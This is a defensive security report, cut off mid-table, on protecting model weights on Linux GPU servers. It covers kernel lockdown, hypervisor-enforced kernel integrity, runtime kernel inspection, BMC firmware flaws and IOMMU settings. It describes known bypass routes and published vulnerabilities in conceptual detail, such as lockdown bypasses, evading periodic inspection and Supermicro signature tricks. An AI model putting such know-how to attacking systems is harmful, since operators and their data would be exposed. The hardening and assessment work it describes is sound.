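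Gedela and Yaswanth recommend confidentiality mode as a defence against the debugger attack their system missed, writing that it restricts root from attaching to running processes. Howells' source doesn't support this, because neither lockdown level has an entry for `ptrace`, the system call debuggers use to attach to a process. The closest entry stops BPF programs from writing to the memory of user programs, which is a different way of reaching the same memory.

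Yama, a kernel feature that operators must configure separately from lockdown, can stop one process from attaching to another. Its strictest setting blocks all attachment until the machine restarts. Even then, root could restart the model server with an altered library, unless appraisal or another control blocks the library.

Lockdown also leaves root with most of its ordinary powers:

| What root does | Consequence for the weights |
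| --- | --- |
| Reads files and process memory | Root can copy the weights |
| Opens the GPU devices | Root can run its own GPU programs through the driver |
| Changes firewall and traffic rules | Root can remove a limit on outgoing data that the node imposes on itself |
| Loads a signed module that has a known flaw | Root may be able to exploit the flaw and enter the kernel |
| Mounts a crafted filesystem | Root may trigger a bug in the filesystem's kernel code |

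The third row affects the 10 Gbit/s limit discussed earlier. The limit needs to be enforced on a network switch or another device that the node's root account does not control.

The operator can set `kernel.modules_disabled` to 1 once the node has loaded all its drivers. The kernel then accepts no more modules, signed or not, until it restarts. This is practical on a server with fixed hardware, but software that loads a module on first use will fail.

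### Signed GPU drivers

NVIDIA's GPU driver includes kernel modules that are not part of the standard kernel. Under lockdown, these modules must be signed with a key the kernel trusts. Some distributions supply signed copies. On other systems, a tool called DKMS rebuilds the modules after each kernel update and signs them on the node with a Machine Owner Key, which the machine's owner adds to the keys the firmware trusts.

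DKMS can undo this protection. To sign modules without an administrator present, the node has to store the private key where root's programs can use it. An intruder with root could then sign a malicious module with the same key, and the kernel would load it despite lockdown. The operator should build and sign the driver on another machine, so that the node needs only the public key.

If an intruder tries to add a new owner key, someone normally has to confirm it at the console during a restart. Shim, the program that starts the bootloader, measures the list of owner keys into PCR 14. A verifier that checks this register would detect the addition.

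According to the manual page, lockdown also accepts an unsigned module, or an unsigned kernel for kexec, if the file passes IMA appraisal. Keys that can sign files for IMA may therefore also authorize kernel code, so they need the same care as the keys that sign modules and kernels.

### Profiling, debugging and transfers between devices

Integrity mode can disrupt some routine work on a GPU node. SystemTap, a Linux tracing tool, usually compiles a new kernel module for each script, and the kernel will reject the module unless the operator signs it. Integrity mode may also break tools that update a network card's firmware by accessing its registers directly, and any program that needs debugfs.

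Confidentiality mode also blocks kprobes and parts of perf, which engineers use to find out why a training job is slow. Some security monitors depend on the same features. Tetragon, for example, could detect the Curing rootkit by hooking deeper in the kernel, but confidentiality mode may block some of those hooks. A reasonable choice is integrity mode on nodes where engineers need tracing, and confidentiality mode on nodes that only serve a model and rely on keeping a secret in the kernel.

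GPUs and network cards often exchange data directly, without copying it through the processor. Lockdown allows this because signed drivers set up the transfers. Any extra module these transfers require needs a signature too.

During set-up, operators often turn off ACS, a PCI Express feature that can route traffic between devices through extra checks, because it slows that traffic. Lockdown blocks scripts that do this by writing to the devices' configuration registers, so the operator has to use a firmware setting or a kernel boot option instead.

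Lockdown does not control what a device does once a driver has started it. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, in the kernel documentation, assumes that the hardware isolates devices that access memory directly. An IOMMU, for example, confines each device to the memory the kernel has assigned to it, but some operators relax or disable it for speed. A compromised network card could then write into kernel memory even with lockdown fully active.

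### The dispute over bypasses

Several people have found ways around lockdown, and distributions have usually treated these bypasses as security flaws. On some kernels, someone at the machine can lift lockdown by pressing a key combination on an attached keyboard, according to an older manual page, Linux man-pages' *kernel lockdown.7*. Launchpad's *Root can lift kernel lockdown via USB/IP* reports that on Ubuntu, root could imitate such a keyboard in software. Ubuntu rated the bug high importance and released a fix.

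Ubuntu's *CVE-2022-21505* concerns the exception for IMA. On a machine without Secure Boot, root could use kexec to defeat lockdown if IMA appraisal was only logging failures. The flaw received a severity score of 6.7. Xen Project's *Linux privcmd driver can circumvent kernel lockdown* (2026) reported a bypass in a driver for the Xen hypervisor, which matters only to nodes that run under Xen.

In June 2020, Jason Donenfeld reported a way to bypass lockdown and load unsigned modules through ACPI, and someone suggested requesting a CVE number for it. Horn (2020), in *lockdown bypass on mainline kernel for loading unsigned modules*, questioned the point of requesting one. He argued that fixing one route from root to the kernel would not make systems meaningfully safer, because developers of filesystems and BPF did not regard such routes as a problem. A reply archived by Openwall (2020) called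 lockdown a best-effort feature that "it'd be crazy to rely on".

The kernel project now takes a similar position in its threat model, which Willy Tarreau wrote and developers merged for Linux 7.1 in May 2026 (*History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst*, 2026). The document does not count "anything performed by the root user in the initial namespace" as a vulnerability. It also excludes bugs that a crafted filesystem triggers, on the grounds that mounting one already requires privilege. It does not mention lockdown. It directs reports about modules from outside the kernel, such as NVIDIA's, to their vendors.

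The lockdown maintainers disagree about the boundary between root and the kernel. Bouchinet, borrowing terms from Kees Cook, describes the feature's purpose as a clear line between user ID zero and the processor's most privileged mode. But the maintainers control only the lockdown code, and the line also depends on developers elsewhere in the kernel who may not recognise it.

Moore (2025), who maintains the framework for Linux security modules, wrote in *[GIT PULL] lsm/lsm-pr-20250725* that lockdown had lacked a dedicated maintainer since it first entered the kernel, "and it has suffered as a result". Bouchinet and Xiu Jianfeng became its maintainers for Linux 6.17. In the offer that Moore accepted in *[PATCH] MAINTAINERS*, they said the feature needed work to ensure that it functioned as intended.

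Horn's argument is a good reason not to rely on lockdown to stop a skilled intruder with root. It is a weaker reason to leave lockdown off, because without lockdown the intruder can use a documented interface and doesn't need a bug. The dispute also affects patching, because a bypass that developers fix as an ordinary bug may never get a CVE number, and an operator who installs only fixes with CVE numbers could miss the fix.

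### Checks on the node

An assessor can run most of these checks in a few minutes, preferably on a test node with the same image:

| Check | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| Read `/sys/kernel/security/lockdown` | `none [integrity] confidentiality`, with brackets around the active level |
| Read `/sys/kernel/security/lsm` | The list includes `lockdown` |
| Try to load a harmless unsigned module | The kernel refuses it |
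| Read the kernel log afterwards | A message that begins with `Lockdown:` and names the program and the restricted action |
| Try to write `none` to the lockdown file | An error |
| Search for private module-signing keys | None on the node |

The change in *BACKPORT* (Cline, 2025) lets ordinary users read the first file too, so that tools such as SystemTap can adapt to lockdown.

That file alone does not show that lockdown is being enforced. The `lsm=` boot setting lists the security modules that the kernel should start, and an operator who uses it must include lockdown in the list, according to the manual page. In Howells' source, the file shows the stored level whether or not the enforcing module has started. A kernel with a list that omits lockdown could therefore show `[integrity]` and block nothing, which the test module would expose.

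`/sys/module/module/parameters/sig_enforce` may show `N` on a node where lockdown rejects unsigned modules, because it reports only the signature-enforcement setting, which is separate from lockdown.

The log messages are also useful after the assessment. A program that repeatedly tries to open `/dev/mem` on a server where nothing needs it is worth investigating. As with IMA's audit records, the node should send these messages to another machine as they appear.

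### Evidence for a remote verifier

A quote has no field for the lockdown level, and an agent that reads the level from the file and reports it is only as trustworthy as the node's root account. The verifier can use the boot measurements instead. If a measured UKI contains `lockdown=integrity`, a matching measurement shows that Monday's kernel started with this setting. Because root cannot lower the level, the measurement is also evidence that lockdown was still in force on Thursday, provided that nobody has compromised the kernel some other way. If integrity mode is the kernel's built-in default, the kernel's hash provides similar evidence.

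Evidence that Secure Boot was on is weaker evidence of lockdown. On the affected Fedora kernels, the Secure Boot measurements would have been correct while lockdown was inactive, so a verifier that relied on them to confirm lockdown would have been wrong. The operator can have the initrd read the lockdown file and attempt an action that lockdown should block, then stop the boot if the file doesn't show the expected mode or the action succeeds. The UKI's measurement covers the initrd, so a node with the correct measurement that finished booting has passed the test. If a service turns on lockdown later in start-up, boot measurements do not show whether it succeeded.

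kexec needs separate attention, because lockdown checks the signature on the new kernel and root may still be able to choose its command line. An intruder could switch to an approved kernel and leave out the lockdown setting, with no change to the boot PCRs. IMA can record the new command line if the policy includes the rule for it. A kernel with lockdown built in would keep its default, and an operator who doesn't use kexec can disable it until the next restart with `kernel.kexec_load_disabled`.

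## Protecting and inspecting the running kernel

Lockdown mode restricts what root can do, but it cannot stop an intruder whose code already runs inside the kernel. Lockdown, IMA and the module signature check are kernel code, so the intruder has enough privilege to switch them off. *Virtualization-assisted Security* (Proskurin, 2025) calls this the kernel self-protection paradox.

A defence outside the kernel avoids the paradox. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, has more privilege than the kernels inside them and can block changes to parts of a kernel's memory. A separate inspector can read the running kernel's memory and report suspicious changes, but does not prevent them.

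### Page tables that the kernel cannot change

The processor uses page tables to translate the addresses that software uses into physical ones. Each entry also sets whether software may read, write or execute that page of memory. Linux marks its own code read-only once it has started. But the kernel also manages the page tables, so an intruder with kernel privilege can mark the code writable again and overwrite it. On x86 processors, the intruder can instead clear one bit in the control register CR0, which makes the processor ignore read-only marks when the kernel writes to memory.

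A hypervisor adds second-stage page tables. The kernel's "physical" addresses become intermediate ones, which the processor translates again using tables that only the hypervisor can change. An access succeeds only if both sets of tables permit it:

| Permissions for a page of kernel code | Read | Write | Execute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel's own table, after an intruder edits it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
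| Second-stage table | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | Yes | No | Yes |

Vu's *Linux Virtualization Based Security (LVBS)* describes LVBS, a project to protect Linux with a hypervisor. The version for Microsoft's Hyper-V divides one virtual machine into two Virtual Trust Levels (VTLs). Linux runs as usual in VTL0, while a secure kernel in VTL1 controls what VTL0 may do with its memory.

1. **Start.** Secure Boot verifies the Linux kernel. That kernel then verifies and starts the secure kernel.
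2. **Pin the registers.** The secure kernel has the hypervisor lock important control registers on each processor. Linux can still write the existing value to CR0, for example, but not a different one.
3. **Set the permissions.** Just before the first user program starts, the secure kernel applies the second-stage permissions in the table below.
4. **End the set-up.** The secure kernel stops accepting set-up requests. From then on, any change to the permissions needs authentication.
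5. **Admit new code.** When root loads a module, the secure kernel checks its signature. Linux adjusts addresses in a module while loading it, so the secure kernel makes the same adjustments to its own copy and compares the two. Only then does it make the module's code executable.
6. **Respond to a violation.** The processor blocks the forbidden access and switches to VTL1, which raises a fault in Linux. The fault kills the responsible thread and, depending on the configuration, can stop the whole kernel.

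| Memory | Second-stage permissions |
| --- | --- |
| Kernel code | Read, execute in kernel mode |
| Kernel's read-only data | Read |
| The secure kernel's memory | None |
| Everything else | Read, write, execute in user mode |

The setting in the last row lets user programs run but prevents the kernel from executing anything in its data. This requires a processor that can store separate execute permissions for the kernel and for user programs. Intel calls this feature Mode-Based Execute Control (MBEC), and AMD's similar feature is Guest Mode Execution Trap (GMET).

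### From SecVisor to Linux on KVM

Seshadri, Luk and colleagues (2007) built SecVisor, an early research system of this kind that used AMD's virtualization hardware to run a single virtual machine. The hypervisor changed memory permissions every time the processor entered or left the kernel. Linux needed small changes to start-up and to module loading and unloading. The part of SecVisor that stayed active had about 1,100 lines of code. Seshadri and colleagues claimed that SecVisor allowed only approved code to run in kernel mode, even if an attacker controlled everything except the processor, the memory controller and the memory chips.

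Windows now includes similar protection, Hypervisor-Protected Code Integrity (HVCI), which Microsoft also calls memory integrity. Separate execute permissions reduce its overhead by removing many switches to the hypervisor. Kohler (2025), in *KVM*, reports up to 24 times fewer switches for Windows virtual machines that use HVCI on KVM, Linux's hypervisor. This is a best case for one type of event and doesn't mean programs run 24 times faster.

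Samsung's phones have Real-time Kernel Protection (RKP), a monitor that runs either in a thin hypervisor or in TrustZone, an isolated part of ARM processors (Samsung Knox, 2016). The kernel can read its page tables but not write to them, so it has to send every change to RKP for approval. Samsung Knox's *Real-time Kernel Protection* still presented RKP as a current feature in March 2025.

Linux has no equivalent in its standard kernel. Heki, short for Hypervisor-Enforced Kernel Integrity, began in 2023 as a proof of concept for KVM. The project aims to merge it into the standard kernel, according to its code page, heki-linux. Salaün (2024), in *Hypervisor-Enforced Kernel Integrity*, limited the third version to pinning control registers. Saenz Julienne (2024), in *KVM*, quotes a developer in the discussion that followed who worried about doing a lot of work that the maintainers might not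 accept.

In *Linux Virtualization Based Security*, Gopinath (2025) lists these patches as KVM's "initial efforts" and notes that they did not create a separate, more privileged environment. Developers seem to have dropped the patches as a stand-alone design, but LVBS still uses Heki as the interface between Linux and the hypervisor.

KVM gained one necessary part in 2026. Bonzini (2026), in *KVM changes for Linux 7.2*, submitted support for MBEC and GMET, which Linus Torvalds merged in June. Other parts were still proposals that summer:

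- Bonzini (2026), in *KVM*, proposed letting the hypervisor's control program block reading, writing or execution of individual pages. The July patches did not yet support MBEC or GMET, failed one test and had a known hole when a virtual machine runs other virtual machines.
- Roedel, in *KVM Planes + SEV-SNP Support*, proposed "planes", KVM's general version of trust levels. Each plane still needed its own memory permissions before KVM could imitate Hyper-V's arrangement.
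- Nambakam (2026), in *VBS/VSM-on-KVM*, combined planes with Heki in 42 kernel patches. The companion patches for QEMU describe the code as a prototype that is not ready for production. An automatic test service could not apply the kernel patches to any version it tried.

Judging by its title, one of the August patches makes module authentication "non-fatal". This suggests that Linux may still load a module after the secure kernel rejects it. That is reasonable while developers test a prototype, but it would remove the protection on a working node.

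The Hyper-V version is further along, but according to Vu's slides, LVBS did not yet support switching kernels with kexec or several features that rewrite kernel code while it runs, including function tracing and some routine optimisations. Operators who need these features would have to wait for support or leave part of the kernel unprotected.

### One blocked attack and three that succeed

Suppose the example node runs under a complete version of LVBS, and an intruder exploits a kernel bug on Thursday. The intruder tries to overwrite the IMA function that extends PCR 10, so that new programs leave no entry in the measurement list. The second-stage table does not permit writing to the function's page, so the processor blocks the change. The intruder could put new code in a data page instead, but the kernel cannot execute it there. Without the hypervisor, either attack could succeed.

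The intruder then changes the user ID of one of the `trainer` account's processes to zero. The kernel creates and replaces the records that hold user IDs whenever someone logs in or a service starts, so they have to be in writable memory. The hypervisor can't distinguish the malicious write from a normal one, so it allows it, and the process gains root's access to the weights.

The stored lockdown level must also stay writable, so an intruder could lower it and make Linux accept an unsigned module. LVBS would still help because the secure kernel checks the module's signature itself.

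A hypervisor can protect selected data if the kernel submits each legitimate change for approval. Samsung added checks on process credentials to its phones, but Shen's *Defeating Samsung KNOX with zero privilege* describes a chain of vulnerabilities that bypassed them and gained root. Each protected structure also adds work for the hypervisor, and developers have to find every place where the kernel legitimately changes that structure.

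Attackers can also reuse code already in the kernel. Wang, Jiang and colleagues report in *Countering Kernel Rootkits with Lightweight Hook Protection* that this technique bypasses SecVisor and similar systems. An attacker who overwrites return addresses on the kernel's stack can make the processor run short pieces of existing code in a new order. On the example node, the sequence might end in the kernel's own function for changing credentials. Every instruction comes from an approved page, so the second-stage tables permit all of them.

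Wang, Jiang and colleagues therefore argue for protecting function pointers and return addresses as well as code. Control-flow integrity, a set of checks that restrict where a program can jump, makes code reuse harder. Vu lists support for these checks in modules as work in progress. These checks would not stop the change to the user ID, because an attacker who can write to kernel memory can make that change without an unusual jump.

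A flaw in the hypervisor can defeat even the protection of code. If the intruder can write to the hypervisor's memory, one change to the second-stage table makes the IMA function writable, and the original attack works. Beniamini (2017) of Google's Project Zero found flaws in Samsung's protective hypervisor. Wang and Jiang's *HyperSafe* questions the usual assumption that a hypervisor is trustworthy, because common hypervisors contain a lot of code and attackers have already escaped from virtual machines.

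### Inspecting live kernel data

Inspection tools can look for kernel changes that page permissions have to allow. *Maat* (Pendergrass, Clemens and colleagues, 2017) describes the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM), which examines important data structures in the running kernel. Unlike boot measurements and IMA, LKIM can check a kernel at any time while it runs.

ADMIN Magazine's *Foundational Security* explains the general method:

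1. Developers analyse the kernel's source code to find the structures that affect security and the position of each relevant value.
2. The operator inspects a clean machine to obtain a baseline, which records where the main structures are and what their normal values look like.
3. On the running node, the inspector starts from those structures, follows pointers to find others, and records the chosen values.
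4. A verifier checks the results against constraints, which are rules that an intact kernel should satisfy.

For example, Linux keeps a table of the addresses of the functions that read, write or delete a file. An attacker can replace the address of the delete function with the address of malicious code, which then runs when someone deletes a file. The inspector finds every such table and compares its addresses with the expected ones. It can therefore detect a new rootkit without a signature for it.

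The verifier cannot simply store one correct address, because Linux normally loads its kernel at a different random address each time it boots. It has to calculate the address:

```
expected address = kernel's base address in this boot
                 + function's offset in this kernel build
```

A hash of the kernel's code has a similar problem. Linux rewrites some of its own instructions during start-up and when an engineer turns on tracing, so the code in memory no longer matches the file on disk. The inspector has to account for each legitimate rewrite. The secure kernel in LVBS must also do this when determining whether to allow a rewrite.

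Other values can't be checked with a simple rule. A user ID of zero is normal for a system service but suspicious for a process that `trainer` started, so the inspector needs the process's history. ADMIN Magazine recommends concentrating on values that determine which code runs. Checking only those values takes less work but could miss the changed user ID.

Linux Kernel Runtime Guard (LKRG), an open-source kernel module, keeps its own record of each process's credentials and compares it with the kernel's. It also checks the kernel's code for unexpected changes.

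The kernel keeps changing its data while an inspector reads it, so a half-finished update can look like corruption. A hypervisor can pause the virtual machine to get a consistent copy. But on a training cluster, pausing one node could delay every node waiting for its results.

### Where the inspector runs

LKRG runs inside the kernel it checks, which makes it easy to add to a bare-metal server. But an intruder who controls the kernel can alter LKRG's code, stored records or reports. LKRG is therefore most useful when an exploit is not designed to disable it, or when it detects the exploit before the intruder has full control. Windows has a similar self-check called PatchGuard, and Outflank's *PatchGuard Peekaboo* (2026) describes ways to hide processes on systems that use it.

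Sending an inspector's results to the TPM does not solve this problem, because the TPM would sign whatever hash the compromised kernel supplied, just as it does for false IMA entries. *Maat* recommends collecting evidence at a higher level of trust than the expected attacker can reach. For an intruder in the kernel, this means running the inspector in the hypervisor, in a secure kernel such as VTL1, or on separate hardware.

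That environment can have flaws too. *PDRIMA* (Mao and Chang, 2025) reviews systems that move the inspector into ARM TrustZone and points out that attackers have also compromised software there. The paper proposes measuring the TrustZone software while it runs, but the measuring code is part of the same TrustZone kernel, so an attacker who took over that kernel might be able to disable the measurements.

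Inspection also misses changes that an attacker undoes before the next check. Suppose an intruder changes a process's user ID to zero for two seconds, opens the file of weights, and changes the ID back. The process can still read the open file after that. If inspections run every 300 seconds and the change comes at a random time relative to them, the chance of catching it is 2/300, or about 0.7%. *Maat* says it targets attackers who change long-lived data, so this attack falls outside its main purpose. Inspection is better suited to a rootkit that stays in memory, because the next check can find it.

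ADMIN Magazine says inspection takes time and computing power but gives no figures for either, and no detection rate. The process-memory tool discussed earlier needed several minutes per pass, but a kernel inspector reads different data and may be much faster. An operator should time the inspector on a busy node and test it by making harmless changes to the structures it is meant to check.

### Adding a hypervisor to a bare-metal GPU node

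Many GPU nodes run Linux directly on the hardware. Adding a hypervisor means that the processor may have to read more page-table entries to find a piece of memory. With four levels in the kernel's tables, it needs up to four reads. With four second-stage levels as well, each of those reads needs a second-stage translation, and so does the final address:

```
4 * (4 + 1) + 4 = 24 reads
```

Processors keep recent translations in a cache, so this worst case is uncommon, and larger memory pages also reduce the slowdown. Calculations on data already in GPU memory don't use these tables. The slowdown should therefore affect mainly data loading and other work on the host's processors, but the operator can only find out how much it matters by testing their own jobs.

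The virtual machine also needs direct access to the eight GPUs and the network cards (device pass-through). These devices can read and write memory without going through the processor's page tables, so the IOMMU has to provide equivalent protection.

A device passed through to a virtual machine commonly has access to all of that machine's memory, including the kernel's code. An intruder who controls the kernel might then instruct a network card to overwrite a page that the processor itself is not allowed to change. SecVisor protected against this by controlling the IOMMU as well as the page tables. Vu's slides describe no such restriction for LVBS, so an assessor should ask whether the IOMMU also makes kernel code read-only for every device.

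The hypervisor also adds software that the operator has to trust. Gopinath counts the hypervisor, the host operating system and the hardware as part of the trusted base. With KVM, the host is a complete Linux kernel with its own bugs and updates. Running only the virtual machine and a few management services on the host reduces its exposure, but the trusted code is still much larger than SecVisor's 1,100 lines.

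### Attesting the hypervisor

On such a node, the physical TPM records the firmware, the hypervisor and any host kernel as they start. The Linux kernel inside the virtual machine usually has a virtual TPM, which the host provides in software. An intruder who controls the host could make that software sign false values, so a verifier also needs a quote from the physical TPM and evidence that the virtual TPM belongs to that host. On a rented virtual machine, the cloud provider controls this evidence, and the customer may not be able to get it.

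The verifier also has to know that the protections are active. Hyper-V's VTL0 starts first and sets up VTL1, which gains its higher privilege only when VTL0 locks it (Jörg Rödel, quoted in Bottomley, 2026, in *kvm*). As with lockdown, boot measurements can't show that this setup succeeded unless the measured kernel stops the boot whenever a step fails.

LVBS includes optional tests that try to change locked registers and protected memory. They run through debugfs, which lockdown blocks, so an assessor would need a test node without lockdown to use them.

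The runtime gap applies to the hypervisor too, because even a correct quote from the physical TPM describes the hypervisor only as it was at boot. The Windows component HyperGuard runs in VTL1 and, according to Outflank, checks the hypervisor and the secure kernel for tampering. But the hypervisor controls the memory that HyperGuard runs in, so an intruder with full control of the hypervisor could probably disable the check.

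## Checking the management controller and the peripheral devices

A hypervisor can protect the kernel from software on the server's main processors, but a GPU server contains many smaller computers with their own processors and firmware. Some of them can restart the server, replace its firmware or write to its memory, and the boot PCRs record little about them.

| Device | What it can reach | What the boot PCRs normally cover |
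| --- | --- | --- |
| BMC | Power, console, boot media, host firmware and, on some designs, host memory | Nothing about the BMC's own firmware |
| Network card | Its own traffic, host memory and sometimes GPU memory | Its option ROM |
| Data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own operating system | The same, plus any storage or encryption it handles for the host | Its option ROM |
| Disk | The data on it and, for most server disks, host memory | Its option ROM, if it has one |
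| GPU | The weights in its memory, host memory and other GPUs | Its option ROM |
| Power and fan controllers | Power, cooling and often a shared bus to the BMC | Nothing |

An option ROM is driver code that a device supplies for the host to use during start-up, for example to boot over the network. The host's firmware hashes this code, normally into PCR 2, and runs it on the host's processor. The device also has separate firmware for its own processor, which it loads from its own flash chip, usually without the host reading it.

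If an intruder replaces the firmware on one of the example node's network cards but leaves the option ROM alone, every boot PCR has the same value after a reboot. An official update often replaces both the firmware and the option ROM, so a verifier may raise an alarm over the update but miss the intruder's firmware.

Kaspersky reported in 2015 that a group it called Equation had reprogrammed hard disk firmware, which gave the group's malware hidden storage that survived reformatting. Bohling's experiment showed that a disk with malicious firmware can also return different data on a later read.

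When a cloud provider rents out whole servers, each customer may have root on the hardware. The *keylime-agent* page from OpenStack, an open-source cloud project, warns that a customer could modify device firmware in ways the provider may not readily detect, and proposes attestation with Keylime as the solution. Keylime attestation would reveal a changed option ROM, but normally not changed firmware on the device itself.

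### What a BMC login provides

The BMC has its own processor, memory, flash chip and operating system. It starts before the host and keeps running when the host is off. The security researcher HD Moore (2026), in *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat conference, lists what one login reaches: the keyboard and screen, the serial console, power, boot media and firmware updates. An intruder could use these in several ways:

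| BMC function | What an intruder could do | Trace in later quotes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power control | Stop jobs or force a restart | A higher reset counter and a new IMA list |
| Virtual media (a disk image that the BMC presents as a USB drive) | Start a different operating system | Different boot measurements |
| Remote console | Type commands as if standing at the server | At most, IMA entries for the programs that run |
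| Host firmware update | Replace the code that takes the first measurements | Possibly none |
| Host memory access | Read secrets or alter the running kernel | None |

Boot attestation works well against an intruder who boots their own operating system from virtual media. If the verifier releases the key to the weights only after a good quote, that operating system does not get the key.

Boot-time attestation may not detect replaced host firmware at all, because a malicious baseboard management controller (BMC) could load firmware that reports approved hashes. Some processors check the first part of the firmware against a key built into the chip, which makes this attack harder.

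A BMC's access to host memory depends on its design. HPE's iLO 4 maps a 16 MB window of host memory into the BMC's address space, and the host's operating system cannot detect when the BMC uses it. Moore cites work from 2019 in which researchers read the keys of the NotPetya malware out of a locked server. An intruder may need to change only a few bytes of the kernel to take over the host, so a 16 MB window may be enough even though it is tiny compared with 1 TB of weights.

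Keylime's threat model excludes attacks that modify a root of trust, such as the BMC or the TPM. A successful Keylime check therefore assumes that nobody has compromised the BMC, and the assessor needs other evidence that this is true.

### From the host into the BMC

An intruder with root on the node may not need a BMC password. Servers commonly have a channel called KCS that lets the host send commands to its own BMC. On OpenBMC, an open-source firmware project, this channel has no login, so commands on it run with administrator rights. Root can use it to create a BMC account, which survives a reinstallation of Linux because it is stored in the BMC's flash memory. OpenBMC has a filter that restricts these commands, but the operator has to turn it on. According to Moore, companies that rent out bare-metal servers disable the channel.

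Pantsdown, a set of hardware-level flaws, gave root even more control. *CVE-2019-6260* (2019) describes the flaws in two widely used BMC chips, the ASPEED AST2400 and AST2500, and credits Andrew Jeffery and four others with finding them. ASPEED had included bridges that let the host reach all of the BMC's memory, partly to help engineers recover a broken BMC. Several of these bridges were on by default and required no login. Root on the host could read or replace the BMC's firmware, change its memory while it ran, or stop its processor until someone disconnected the power.

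Firmware can close the bridges, but this is easy to get wrong. The obvious setting for one bridge blocks writes but still allows reads. Restarting the BMC in the wrong reset mode reopens the bridges until its firmware closes them again. A complete fix can require updates to both the BMC and the host firmware, and OpenBMC left it to each server maker to opt in. Nobody had investigated other chips at the time, so the results do not show whether the later AST2600 is safe.

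The iLOBleed implant shows what an attacker can do after compromising a BMC. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* reports that the Iranian security company Amnpardaz found it on HPE servers in Iran. The attackers had added a malicious module to the iLO firmware. They could install it over the network or from the host as root, so disconnecting the BMC's network cable did not prevent infection. The implant repeatedly wiped the server's disk after Amnpardaz discovered it.

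iLOBleed blocked firmware updates and displayed the new version number anyway. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* notes that this makes the malware hard to detect. The best sign was that the web interface looked different from the one that belonged to the displayed version, though a later implant could easily copy the right one. An operator therefore cannot rely on a BMC's own report of its firmware version.

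In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's forum, a customer reports that HPE support said it had fixed the flaw in 2017. But on most of these servers, an attacker could get around the fix by installing an older, vulnerable firmware version. Only the Gen10 series had a setting the operator could turn on to block downgrades.

### From the network into the BMC

Many server makers use AMI's MegaRAC firmware in their BMCs. In 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC's version of Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers. The BMC accepted a field in the web request as proof that the request came from its own host. Anyone who could reach the interface over the network could forge that field and gain administrator access without a password.

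Eclypsium's *A Historic First* lists the consequences, including altering the BMC or host firmware, sending voltage commands that destroy hardware, and forcing endless restarts. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* shows that the US agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025 and gave federal agencies until 16 July to act. It was the first BMC flaw on the list. The listing confirms that someone has exploited the flaw, but it doesn't show how often or against what kind of server.

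An older weakness has no patch because it is part of IPMI 2.0, the management protocol that Redfish is replacing. Before a user logs in, the BMC sends a value computed from that user's password, and an attacker can test guesses against this value without contacting the BMC again. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) describes a scan by the security company Lava, which found 36,872 servers with IPMI open to the internet. Of these, 24,650 disclosed such values, and more than 30% of the values came from easily guessed passwords. The exposed machines included modern servers at GPU providers, some of which still had factory passwords.

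A BMC kept off the internet can still be attacked from the internal network. Moore compared devices found in an internet scan with about 130,000 devices on companies' internal networks. About 47% of the internal devices disclosed a password value, compared with 19% of those on the internet. The internal devices belonged to customers of runZero, the company Moore co-founded, so they are not a random sample. Still, an intruder who controls one node may find the BMCs of neighbouring nodes easier to enter than their operating systems.

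Moore's research also produced 123 confirmed findings in 2026. Kerner, in *Out of band, out of mind*, describes a flaw in OpenBMC that makes the BMC fall back on a default key built into its code, so an attacker can log in as any user. Supermicro's newest servers and NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs use the same code base. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* also lists HPE iLO, Dell iDRAC and AMI MegaRAC among the affected products. runZero began publishing the critical OpenBMC flaws on 15 September in todb's post *Lights Out* (2026).

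With the new findings, an attacker could enter 23% of the devices on the internet and 29% of those on internal networks without cracking a password, according to Moore's slides. The figures in Kerner's article are 21% and about a third. The two sources differ more on the shares before the research, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Moore told the DEF CON conference that an intruder can go on to take over the boot process and then the host. Taking over the boot process should change the boot measurements if the intruder starts different software. Moving from the BMC directly into host memory would not change them, but his slides describe the step from BMC firmware to the host as the hardest in the attack chain.

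Two other flaws from 2026 exposed BMCs in different ways. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* describes one that let anyone who could reach a Cisco BMC change its administrator's password (CVE-2026-20093, rated 9.8 out of 10). OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes the other, in Ironic, software that deploys bare-metal servers. This flaw let a user with permission to deploy a node send commands to the node's BMC, even if the user had no access to the BMC's network.

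### Valid signatures on altered Supermicro firmware

BMCs normally check a signature before they install new firmware. Researchers at the security company Binarly defeated Supermicro's check several times without breaking the signature. An attacker who already has administrator access to the BMC can use the attack to install a lasting implant.

The weakness was that the BMC relied on a table in each firmware image to choose which regions to verify. It hashed the regions listed in the table and checked the signature against the result. Ivanov (2025) explains in *Broken Trust* that an attacker could put new code in an active region, keep the original code in unused space, and point the table at the original. The hash and signature still matched, so the BMC installed the altered image.

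| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January 2025 | Supermicro patches CVE-2024-10237, which NVIDIA researchers had found |
| September 2025 | Binarly discloses a way around the patch (CVE-2025-7937) and a similar flaw on other boards (CVE-2025-6198) |
| January 2026 | Supermicro patches two more bypasses, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007 |

One of the boards Ivanov tested, the X13SEM-F, had a hardware root of trust for its BMC that checked only the bootloader at start-up, so the BMC ran an altered kernel. A product sheet that lists a root of trust does not show how much of the firmware it covers.

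Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, confirms that the latest patches stop these attacks on the two boards he examined. He is still concerned that Supermicro did not replace its signing keys, and that on the X13SEM-F it put the new checks in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker with root on the BMC could bypass them. Binarly sells tools for finding such flaws, but it published its test images, so others can check the result.

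### Direct memory access and the IOMMU

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read and write memory without the processor copying the data. A network card, for example, writes an incoming packet into host memory and then notifies the processor. If nothing restricts the card, malicious firmware on it could also overwrite the kernel or cached copies of programs.

The IOMMU restricts devices in much the same way as page tables restrict programs:

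1. A driver asks the kernel for a buffer that the device may use.
2. The kernel adds an entry for that buffer to the device's IOMMU table and gives the device an address.
3. When the device uses the address, the IOMMU translates it. If the table has no entry, the IOMMU blocks the access and reports a fault.
4. After the transfer, the kernel removes the entry.

How much protection this gives depends on the settings:

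| Setting | What a compromised device could reach |
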